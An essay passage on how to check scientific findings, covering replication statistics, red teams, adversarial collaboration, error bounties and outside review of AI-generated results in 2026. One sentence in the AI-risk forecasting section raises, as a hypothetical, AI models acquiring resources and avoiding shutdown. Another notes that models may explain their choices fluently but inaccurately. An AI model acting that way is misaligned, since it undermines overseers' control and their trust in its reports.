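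Now suppose the team had tested 150 pupils in each group and again found a gain of 2.5 points. The interval would narrow to between 0.2 and 4.8, and the repeat would change from a failure to a success by the first criterion. But if the school district needs a gain of at least 5 points to justify the price, the larger study would weaken the case for buying the app, because the interval would exclude a gain that large.

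The interval criteria also have faults. If two equally large studies measure the same effect, the estimate from one will fall outside the other's 95 percent interval about 17 percent of the time, because both estimates contain random error. If the repeat is four times as large, as with the 200 pupils, the original's estimate will fall outside the repeat's interval about 38 percent of the time. Lakens (2016) considers the psychology project's use of this measure a mistake and calls the resulting percentage basically impossible to interpret. The reverse test, which checks whether the repeat's estimate falls inside the original's interval, is lenient towards small and imprecise originals. This is largely why the cancer project's success rate was 43 percent by that test and 18 percent by the other. The prediction interval allows for random error in both studies, but as Errington and colleagues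 point out, the more uncertain the original finding, the harder it is for any repeat to contradict it.

Pooling the original study with its repeat gave the highest of SCORE's success rates, 74.8 percent, but the pooled figure includes the original result, so it isn't an independent test. A replication team would do better to publish both estimates, the difference between them, and whether the repeat rules out an effect large enough to matter.

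### When a repeat fails, which study is wrong?

The main objection to all this work is that a failed repeat may only show that the second laboratory did the experiment badly or under different conditions. The sociologist Harry Collins gave the problem its best-known form in *Changing Order* (1985), after studying physicists arguing about gravitational waves. Around 1970 Joseph Weber reported detecting these waves, but other groups built detectors and saw nothing convincing. The physicists couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves for it to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*.

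Collins had also followed laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one. But everyone could tell who had the skill, because a working laser burns through its target. The regress becomes a problem only when the disputed result is also the evidence of the experimenter's competence.

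Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, argued that the 2015 psychology project contained three statistical errors and that its data were consistent with high reproducibility. They also complained that some repeats had departed badly from the originals. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and its repeat asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. Gilbert and colleagues found that repeats succeeded about 60 percent of the time when the original authors had endorsed the protocol in advance, and about 15 percent of the time when they hadn't. They concluded that the departures had biased the project towards failure.

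That gap has other possible explanations. The blogger deevybee (2018) points out that some authors were counted as not endorsing a protocol because they never replied, and that the argument assumes authors withheld endorsement only because of departures from the original method. An author who suspects that a result is weak might also be slower to endorse an attempt to repeat it. The project's members replied in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016) that Gilbert and colleagues had drawn causal conclusions from selected correlations, and that the data permitted both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about psychology but didn't yet warrant either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed the statement that pessimism wasn't warranted.

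*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole et al., 2020) tested the objection more directly, using ten of the psychology project's studies whose original authors had raised concerns about the repeat's design. Many laboratories ran both the project's protocols and new versions revised with expert reviewers. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. The revisions hardly helped, even though the objection had a particularly good chance of being right in these cases. Still, ten studies can't settle the matter for all of psychology.

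The evidence from biology is more mixed. In the cancer project, success was not consistently associated with whether the original authors shared materials or with the quality of their clarifications. In Brazil, repeats that strayed further from the original protocol, as judged by the committee that couldn't see the results, showed larger drops in effect size, and more experienced teams got slightly stronger results. Even so, removing the repeats that the committee considered invalid barely changed the overall success rates. Repeats of the same experiment also differed less from each other than from the original, which would be odd if the laboratories had been making random mistakes. But the laboratories could all have made the same mistake or worked under conditions that suppressed the effect.

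A team can partly escape Collins's circle by testing its competence on something that isn't in dispute. The philosopher Allan Franklin made this argument about gravitational waves, pointing out that Weber's critics had fed artificial pulses into the detectors and that their own detectors registered the pulses better than Weber's did. Collins answered that this helps only if a real wave resembles the artificial pulse. In biology, the 80 percent threshold for the marker gene was a similar test. The laboratory missed the threshold, so it knew before anyone looked for the disputed effect that it couldn't run a fair test. If it had reached the threshold and then found no effect, a general charge of incompetence would have been much less convincing.

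Changed conditions are harder to handle, because someone has to decide which ones matter. SCORE's researchers give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its stimulus. A repeat today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about. Authors should have to answer such questions before the repeat begins. If they name a necessary condition only after the repeat fails, they may be right, but they have proposed a new, narrower claim that needs its own test.

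### What changes when an AI made the finding

A team checking an AI-generated finding could start with better records than the cancer project had. An agent works through commands and files, so a lab can save all of them, including those from analyses the agent tried and dropped. Human researchers seldom record their dropped analyses and may not remember them. With the full log, a team could count how many ways the agent looked for a pattern, then test the discarded analyses along with the published one. But most of the AI research systems that Ding and colleagues examined don't release such logs.

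The log records what the agent did, but may not record why. Suppose an agent left 12 genomes out of an analysis. A human author asked for the reason might give an honest answer, or at least a revealing one. The model will give a fluent explanation that may have nothing to do with what caused the choice, and the people who signed the paper may never have noticed the missing genomes. The sensible response is to vary every unexplained step. If the result holds when the team puts the genomes back, the reason for leaving them out hardly matters. If it doesn't, the team can report that the finding depends on a choice nobody can justify.

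If a model hasn't been released, the team can still rerun any code it wrote and repeat experiments without its help. But some findings depend on judgements the model made, such as which of several thousand gene families looked interesting or which images showed a diseased cell. Only the lab that owns the model can generate those judgements again. The team could ask for supervised access to the same version of the model, but would then depend on the lab. Alternatively, it could have people make the judgements under a written rule and see whether the conclusion holds. This takes longer but is more useful, because it tests whether the finding is true for anyone who doesn't own the model.

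If an AI agent wrote the protocol and a robot or contract laboratory carried it out, the original lab can't easily blame a failed replication on outsiders' lack of skill, because its own result came from written instructions. It can still blame a batch of reagent or the room temperature, and a model can generate hundreds of plausible objections like these in an afternoon. A small replication team couldn't investigate them all, so it should ask the lab to list the necessary conditions before the experiment starts.

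## Red teams, devil's advocates and paid error hunters

A faithful repeat copies any mistake in the original design. Suppose the tutoring app from the earlier examples went only to pupils whose parents had asked for it. Those pupils may have had more help at home, which would raise their scores with or without the app. A repeat that recruited pupils in the same way would probably find the gain again, and a repeat with 10,000 pupils would measure it very precisely. To find the mistake, someone has to question how the pupils were chosen. Organised attack assigns particular people to look for problems that careful repeats would reproduce, such as hidden assumptions, coding errors and confounds (other differences between the groups, like help at home).

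Researchers tend to check their own work more carefully when the result is unexpected. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, ran an experiment inside a recruitment test for research jobs at a large economic organisation. They randomised whether a simple coding error would produce an expected or an unexpected result. Candidates who made the error were 20 percent more likely to catch it when the result was unexpected. An attacker who expects a different result than the author does should therefore catch some errors that the author had no reason to look for. But attackers have the same habit, and may not recheck their own analysis when it makes a finding fail.

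Governments, forecasters and scientists have organised attacks in several ways.

| Form | Who attacks | What they see | Reward | Who rules on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B, 1976 | Outside critics of the CIA's estimates | The CIA's secret files | Influence on policy | The CIA's director |
| CIA Red Cell | A few CIA analysts | The agency's intelligence | Salary | Nobody |
| Devil's advocate | A member told to oppose the group | Whatever the group sees | None | The group |
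| Adversarial collaboration | Both sides of a dispute | Data from a test they design together | Joint publication | Often an arbiter both accept |
| Red Team Challenge, 2020 | Five volunteers with different skills | Manuscript, materials, data and code | $200 each, plus gifts to charity | A neutral arbiter |
| ERROR, since 2024 | A specialist reviewer | Paper, materials, data and code | A fee, plus a bonus that rises with severity | A member of the project |

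### Team B and the Red Cell

In the mid-1970s an advisory board to President Ford complained that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush, who ran the agency in 1976, let panels of outsiders write competing estimates from the same secret files. Two panels covered air defence and missile accuracy. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the third, now usually called Team B, which covered Soviet strategic objectives. According to its own report, the organisers deliberately picked members who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

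The panel reasonably argued that CIA analysts counted Soviet weapons but neglected their purpose in Soviet doctrine, and assumed that Soviet planners thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. Recounting the missiles would not have exposed that assumption.

Team B then made assumptions of its own, and nobody was assigned to challenge them. In *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993), Anne Hessing Cahn writes that the panel looked for a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound, found no evidence of one, and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. It also expected them to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that the panel had represented only one segment of opinion.

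The selection would have been defensible, on the grounds that the CIA's analysts already represented the other side and a balanced panel would have added little, if someone without a stake had then weighed the two reports. Instead the decision went back to the CIA's director, who was under political pressure, with the press already reporting on the dispute. A CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates written between 1974 and 1986 had consistently overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. On that question, Team B was pushing the agency to overestimate even more.

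A replication team could go wrong in the same way without anyone acting in bad faith. A foundation that considers AI science mostly hype might hire ten excellent researchers who all share that view, and their failed replications would seem to confirm each other independently. Whoever chooses the members has much control over what they find, so the team needs a rule for choosing them that doesn't depend on their opinion of the finding.

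The CIA's Red Cell works on a smaller scale. The agency's director, George Tenet, set it up within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked for papers that would make senior officials uncomfortable. Its analysts write short speculative papers, each with a notice that it offers an alternative view meant to provoke thought. One that leaked in 2010 considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. There is no public count of how often the Red Cell has been right, and a count might not mean much for papers that explore possibilities. Replication teams could easily add a similar notice to their own speculative objections. "The repeats could be a sequencing artefact" is a useful suggestion from an attacker, but readers should be able to tell it from a demonstrated error.

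### Assigned and sincere dissent

The devil's advocate began as an official of the Catholic Church. From 1587 his job was to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by calling the candidate's miracles fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983 and later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks replacing an assigned critic with a sincere one was an improvement.

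Nemeth describes the two experiments behind this opinion in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. Nemeth's team had written all the messages in advance. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that at least two of the other three agreed. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used the same words.

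People who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their original position. The technique is meant to have the opposite effect.

In the second experiment, groups proposed solutions to a management problem. The experiment tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose views were unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. None significantly changed the number or quality of the solutions; only a sincere dissenter who hadn't been assigned the role did. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

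Some researchers recommend red teams as a stronger kind of devil's advocate, but Nemeth doubts that red teams will do better. The experiments don't settle this, because they measured how people think after hearing an objection, not whether the group reached a correct answer. A replication team also has to find the objection. If an attacker shows that a script dropped 12 genomes by mistake, it makes no difference whether the attacker believed in the enzyme system.

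Sincerity probably matters more for objections that depend on judgement, such as a complaint that a control experiment is too weak, because authors can dismiss these as something the attacker was paid to say. Recruiting people who already doubt the finding would help, but Team B's organisers chose their panel that way. A team could use sincere doubters if it also assigned people who expect the finding to hold, and gave neither group a say in the final verdict.

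### A checklist for doubting yourself

Intelligence agencies have also tried to make analysts challenge their own conclusions. The foreword to the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts* recommends "structured analytic techniques" for this, and American law has required them since 2004. One of the best known is *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

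The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent. Only the negative ratings count. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, show how this can go wrong. Suppose hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B wins because its negative ratings total −1 and A's total −2, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly favour A.

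Researchers tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in it and had to use it, while the others could work however they liked. All of them had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each, such as speaking a certain language. The right answer was the Conda, which the standard rules of probability made the most likely tribe, at 46 percent.

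Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work. Thirty-six percent of those using the technique chose the Conda tribe, compared with 33 percent of the others. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. The technique gives no guidance on using such figures. Only five trained analysts followed its rule of counting negative evidence alone, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table.

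The analysts' probability estimates were no better with the technique. On average, they missed the correct figures by 26 percentage points with it and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Trained analysts were much better at judging which traits were informative, but this didn't make their conclusions more accurate.

The two publications report the same experiment, so they shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. The task also supplied all the hypotheses. A real investigator has to think of them, and a table might help with that. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a technique that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. That presumption is fair, but it needs to be tested separately.

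Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues argue more generally, in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), that agencies design these techniques to counter one bias, such as overconfidence, without measuring whether they push people too far into the opposite one. Breaking a judgement into many small ratings may also add random error, because an analyst makes each rating slightly differently every time. Replication teams could also overcorrect by rejecting too many sound findings. A team could check for this by mixing well-established findings and papers with planted errors into its work, then counting how many sound findings it rejects and how many planted errors it misses.

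Most of the British analysts gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100 percent. When Mandel and colleagues simply adjusted the figures to total 100 percent, the average error fell by 35 percent. Averaging across all 50 analysts as well brought the total reduction to 61 percent, and most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three people. Some of that gain was arithmetic, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, but averaging improved the ranking of the hypotheses only when the judgements were real. This suggests that a replication team may make better use of its time by having two or three people attack a finding separately and then combining their judgements than by giving one person a more elaborate form to fill in.

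### Opponents who design the test together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised, people who disagree design a study together. They write down in advance what each side predicts and what result would change their minds. A third person accepted by both sides often settles arguments about the design. The two sides publish together and can add separate comments if they still disagree about what the result means.

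When a replication fails, joint experiments can help the two sides find out why instead of arguing over who did it wrong. In an early case, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had got contradictory results on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran experiments together and published them in 1988. Much of the difference came from how they had assigned goals to people who had no say in them. Latham's experimenters gave reasons for the goal, while Erez's just announced it. Neither researcher had thought of this as an important part of the method.

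Kahneman joined a similar effort to re-examine his 2010 conclusion, reached with Angus Deaton, that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth had later found that it kept rising. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the two men reanalyzed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as facilitator and found that happiness did level off, but only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. Happy people could too easily give the top answers in the older survey, so it had mostly measured degrees of unhappiness. Repeating either study exactly would have confirmed its original conclusion.

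Opponents don't always get this far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held a tournament in which 169 people estimated the risk of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, put it at 0.38 percent. Several months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

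In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, an exercise it describes in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). For eight weeks they read and discussed each other's arguments. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's mind, and concentrated on those that would have an answer by 2030. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said their changes had little to do with the arguments. The best crux they found was whether evaluators would see AI models acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would have closed only about 5 percent of the gap.

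Both sides understood each other reasonably well by the end, and they disagreed mainly about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an unusual prediction needs. No experiment could resolve those disagreements within eight weeks. A dispute over whether a phage produces certain RNAs is more promising, because a laboratory can get an answer in months. The evidence supports using adversarial collaboration to agree on a test, rather than relying on discussion to bring the sides together.

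### Paying people to find errors

The closest precedent is a small trial in 2020 of a paid attack on a scientific study. The psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors offered a manuscript that they were about to submit to a journal. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, report that 22 people volunteered to attack it. The organisers randomly chose five to cover five areas: emotion research, study design, statistics, reproducibility of the code, and a wildcard. Each attacker received $200 and had three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code.

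They filed 107 reports. The arbiter, Ruben Arslan, had no stake in the paper, though he had already offered bounties for errors in his own papers, as he explains in *Bug Bounty Program*. He counted 18 separate problems that deserved a reward, five of them major. Two were previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation (something the experimenters did to participants to produce the effect). Others included a poor sample size calculation and a wrongly reported statistical test. The authors postponed submission and began a new study.

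The organisers conclude only that the approach is feasible, and a test on one manuscript can support little more than that. Nobody gave the same paper to ordinary reviewers for comparison, so it isn't clear how many of the five major errors they would have missed.

ERROR is a longer trial based at the University of Bern. The psychologists Malte Elson, Ian Hussey and Arslan modelled it on the bug bounties that software companies pay for finding security flaws. The University of Bern's *ERROR* lists a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs for February 2024 to January 2028. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (August 2024), a reviewer receives up to 1,000 francs for checking a highly cited psychology paper, plus a bonus for errors, to a maximum of 2,500 francs. Authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and supplying their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds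 only minor errors or none.

The first reviewer was the Stanford neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, who checked a paper by Jan Wessel on how people stop themselves from acting. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Poldrack rechecked 10 percent of the studies in the paper's literature review and found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked papers and some wrongly copied numbers. None changed the conclusions. Wessel then had trainees recheck everything, and they found more mistakes and introduced new ones. Wessel ran a simulation and estimated a 96 percent chance that at least one error remained. A clean verdict from such a review means only that the reviewer found nothing serious, so the paper may still contain errors.

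ERROR's verdict was harsher on a 2018 study that linked regional racial bias to the use of lethal force by police. In January 2025, the project announced that Will Lowe had found a major error affecting a core conclusion, and it recommended a correction (ERROR, 2025). A researcher whose comment the project reposted thought the error sounded like the common mistake of trying to control for population by dividing the outcome by it.

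ERROR planned 100 reviews in four years. Elson told the statistician Andrew Gelman (*The ERROR project*, 2025) that it had published four by July 2025, one of which found a major error. With four papers, the 95 percent interval for the share with a major error runs from about 5 to 70 percent. The slow start seems mostly due to a lack of willing authors. ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors consent, and by August 2024 only 17 of the 134 it had approached had done so. Authors who expect to pass are presumably more willing to take part, so even 100 reviews wouldn't give the error rate for psychology. *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still lists as goals estimating how common errors are and calculating whether finding them is worth the money.

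### Do bounties reward trivial or unfair attacks?

Anyone paid for each error they find has a reason to report typos as errors and to exaggerate how serious real errors are. The organisers of both projects expected this and tried several safeguards.

A severity scale reduced the payout in the Red Team Challenge. The announcement, *Get your research project reviewed by the Red Team* (2020), promised $100 to charity for every critical problem, up to $2,000. Under that rule, 18 problems would have earned $1,800. Arslan instead allowed $100 for problems that might invalidate a conclusion, $20 for minor ones that affected reproducibility and $10 for easy fixes, for a total of $660. He also refused to pay twice for the same problem. About five in six of the original reports earned nothing, so sorting them was a substantial part of the work.

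The attackers couldn't keep the bonus, either. They received $200 whatever they found, and they told the organisers that the donations hadn't motivated them much. The organisers had also decided against offering co-authorship, because a critic who hopes to share credit for the paper has a reason not to discredit it.

ERROR pays the bonus to the reviewer personally, which makes exaggeration more tempting and the ruling on the reviewer's report more important. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, a supervisor evaluates the report and sends it to the authors for a reply, and the project then recommends anything from a small correction to a retraction. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* found minor errors in a study that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction, and did not call for a correction. The policing study's authors replied publicly, and several scientists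 praised their reply as a model. This is encouraging, but the supervisor belongs to a project that has an interest in showing that looking for errors is worthwhile. An outside arbiter would have less interest in the outcome.

Paying authors for a clean result is the weakest safeguard. It may make an invitation seem friendlier, but authors care far more about their reputations than about 250 francs, and the sum would be trivial to an AI lab. Paying reviewers a decent fee even when they find nothing matters more. ERROR pays such a fee, but its largest rewards still go to reviewers who find serious errors. A replication team could pay its members the same for a thorough report whether or not the finding held up, with a bonus for catching planted errors and a deduction for false alarms.

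So far there is more evidence that attackers have reasons to be gentle than that they attack unfairly. Wessel went to college with Elson, and the two discussed which of Wessel's papers to use. Hussey told Nature that suitable reviewers are often PhD students or postdocs with careers to protect, so the project tries to match reviewers with authors of similar standing. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that an author could plant an error and split the bounty with a friend who reported it. The organisers replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose reviewers, and that nobody is likely to spoil an important paper in the hope of a small payment years later.

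AI has created a different problem for bounties that anyone can claim, by making reports very easy to produce. The physicist Garrett Lisi recounts in FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* that in September 2026 an AI agent claimed $100 he had offered in 2007 for sign errors in his online notes. That was a fair use of the offer. But Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that the software platform had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July because of such a flood. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has paid readers for finding errors in his books for decades, stopped examining new reports in November, when, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7* (2026), they were arriving faster than he could check them.

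Most of the reports in the sample Knuth looked at described real mistakes that other readers had already found. He plans to resume for each book once he has published an updated list of its known errors. A replication team could avoid most duplicate reports by commissioning named reviewers, as ERROR does. If it also wanted tips from the public, it would need to publish each confirmed error immediately and pay only the first person to report it.

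## How outside experts checked AI findings in 2026

In 2026 people outside the AI labs checked several AI-generated findings, though never as a standing team. The designers of one encryption scheme checked an attack on it, and a new panel of cryptographers assessed another result within two weeks. These cases are closer to the proposal than the replication projects and red teams are, because the findings came from AI. Useful questions about each case are who checked the finding, who chose the checkers, how long they had, what they saw and tested, and what nobody checked.

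### HAWK and AES

On 28 July, Anthropic published two attacks on encryption methods that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found largely by itself. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), each attack cost about $100,000 in model usage.

One attack was on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The key's owner has a description of the grid that is easy to work with, and computing it from the awkward description everyone else has is supposed to take impossibly long. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would let an attacker work in about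 half as many dimensions, and Mythos Preview found such a symmetry in HAWK's grid.

The Hacker News gives these estimates of the work an attack requires. Lowering the exponent by one halves the work.

| Version | Before | After | Can the released code attack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | Yes |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | No |

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, four to eight weeks before publication. On 29 July the designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from the competition, because the simple repairs, such as doubling its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive. Their confirmation is unusually good evidence because they understood the scheme better than anyone and had every reason to find a mistake in the attack.

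The attack was also easy to test. Anthropic's code takes a public key, runs for an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, and signs a message with the key it recovers. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the competition, supplies a program that accepts or rejects the signature. Like the laser in Harry Collins's study, which either burned through its target or didn't, this test leaves little room to argue about the experimenter's skill. Anyone could generate a new key and try it. But The Hacker News found no independent run when it looked on 29 July, and Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether the designers had read the proof, run the code or both. The two larger versions are the ones people would have used, but the figures for them are calculations that nobody can confirm by running the attack.

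A careful reviewer would also have asked what the attack halves, because published accounts differ. Anthropic wrote that it effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half, and Pulles put the loss of security at almost 50 percent in a talk listed in CWI's *RISC Seminars (Research on Information Security and Cryptology)*. The exponents in the table fall by 28 to 41 percent. The designers confirmed the narrower claim that the attack roughly halves the block size, which largely determines how much work the attacker's main calculation takes.

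The other attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, weakened to seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but it requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, so no one can run it. Anthropic's code instead recovers complete keys from a miniature cipher and measures parts of the attack on real AES. The model took a week to find the attack. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was right. Anthropic also consulted academics about whether its findings were valid, but AES was not a competition entry with a team of designers to defend it.

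The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green judged the two results "very different in quality" in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Anthropic published both on the same day, but they were very different to check. A team planning its workload would benefit from first asking whether a finding comes with a test that outsiders can run.

### Matrix multiplication and machine-checked proofs

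Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25. Outside researchers have since proved the result again, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On 24 November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, which surprised the many researchers who had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

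Proving a theorem again is the closest thing mathematics has to replication. A reader can miss a gap in a proof because the wording is persuasive, but someone rebuilding the proof has to fill the gap or get stuck. The outside researchers also didn't need OpenAI's model, its data or a record of how the model worked, because they could see from the published theorem exactly what they had to prove. Someone trying to repeat the enzyme search would need all three.

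OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. The kernel, the program that verifies each step, applies the same checks regardless of a proof's length or author, so a machine-checked proof settles whether the stated theorem follows. The formal statement may still not mean what its authors intended, a problem that the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls the faithfulness gap.

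Lean can verify a theorem that is false in ordinary arithmetic. Division by zero is normally undefined, but Lean's standard library sets the result to 0 so that division always returns a value. A valid Lean proof can therefore show that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, by choosing x = 0. Anyone who knew this convention and read the formal statement would see the problem immediately, but they could not detect it from an announcement that Lean had verified the theorem.

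People can close the gap without reading the whole proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Nobody is going to read the proof's 13 million lines, but the theorem itself, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is more than 2, fits on one line and uses ideas that most readers know. A formal statement about the resources a quantum attack needs is harder to check. The statement has to define the quantum computer, the lattice problem and what counts as a step, and a mistake in any definition could mean that a correct proof proves the wrong theorem. A team reviewing machine-checked proofs should spend most of its time on the statements and their definitions.

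People also have to judge whether a theorem is new, by searching the literature and asking specialists, and work out what it implies in practice. For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 reduces the work by a factor of about 3, but the exponent doesn't account for fixed overheads. If the new method had a thousand times the overhead of the old one (an invented figure), it would be faster only for matrices with more than 10²⁵ rows, so no computer would ever run it, even though the theorem would still be true.

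### The lattice results

The lattice case is the fullest example of outside review, partly because the possible consequences were so serious. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to study the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards intended to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM, which helps two computers agree on a secret key, already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare. Anthropic produced four papers, three supporting the security of some lattice systems and one describing a new quantum attack.

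*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The reviewers had two weeks before Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its assessment the same day.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most work at universities or research institutes in the United States, Europe and Asia, and several have ties to companies. Some have spent their careers studying lattices, and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both standards. This expertise allowed the group to reach a verdict in two weeks, but it also meant that at least one member had a professional stake in the answer.

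It is not publicly known who convened the group or whether anyone pays it, and its website names no founder or funder. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, drew attention to the group on X and then wrote that it was independent and "not an Anthropic group", according to Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026). Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member and MIT professor, hosted a closed-door meeting in November where researchers discussed Anthropic's work, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026), a summary of a report in The Information, describes this as a meeting of the group itself. It seems clear that Anthropic decided which cryptographers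 would see the drafts first, since the group wrote that the company had shared them with "several of us".

In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group mainly concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than already known attacks. Those earlier attacks are themselves far beyond practical reach. The new attack matters because of how the computation it needs scales.

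Cryptographers want the computation needed for an attack to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For Anthropic's attack, it grows *quasi-polynomially*, which is much slower. In an invented example with simpler formulas than the real ones, an older attack takes 2^n steps, where n is the size of each structured piece of the lattice, and a new attack takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²) steps.

| n | Older attack | New attack |
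|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |

The new attack is far too slow to be useful at n = 256 but much faster than existing attacks at n = 4,096. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more pieces, so neither standard reaches the sizes at which such an attack would be faster. Cryptographers worry that somebody might find a version with a much smaller overhead.

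The group disclosed that it had used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. It wrote that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. The assessment doesn't name the models or show the calculation. If the models came from Anthropic, the makers and the checkers might have shared some mistakes. That probably doesn't matter much here, because even if the estimate were too high by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about a million trillion trillion, the attack would still need more than 2⁹⁰⁰ operations. An ordinary missed shortcut wouldn't change the verdict, though a new idea might, and the group expects the attack to improve.

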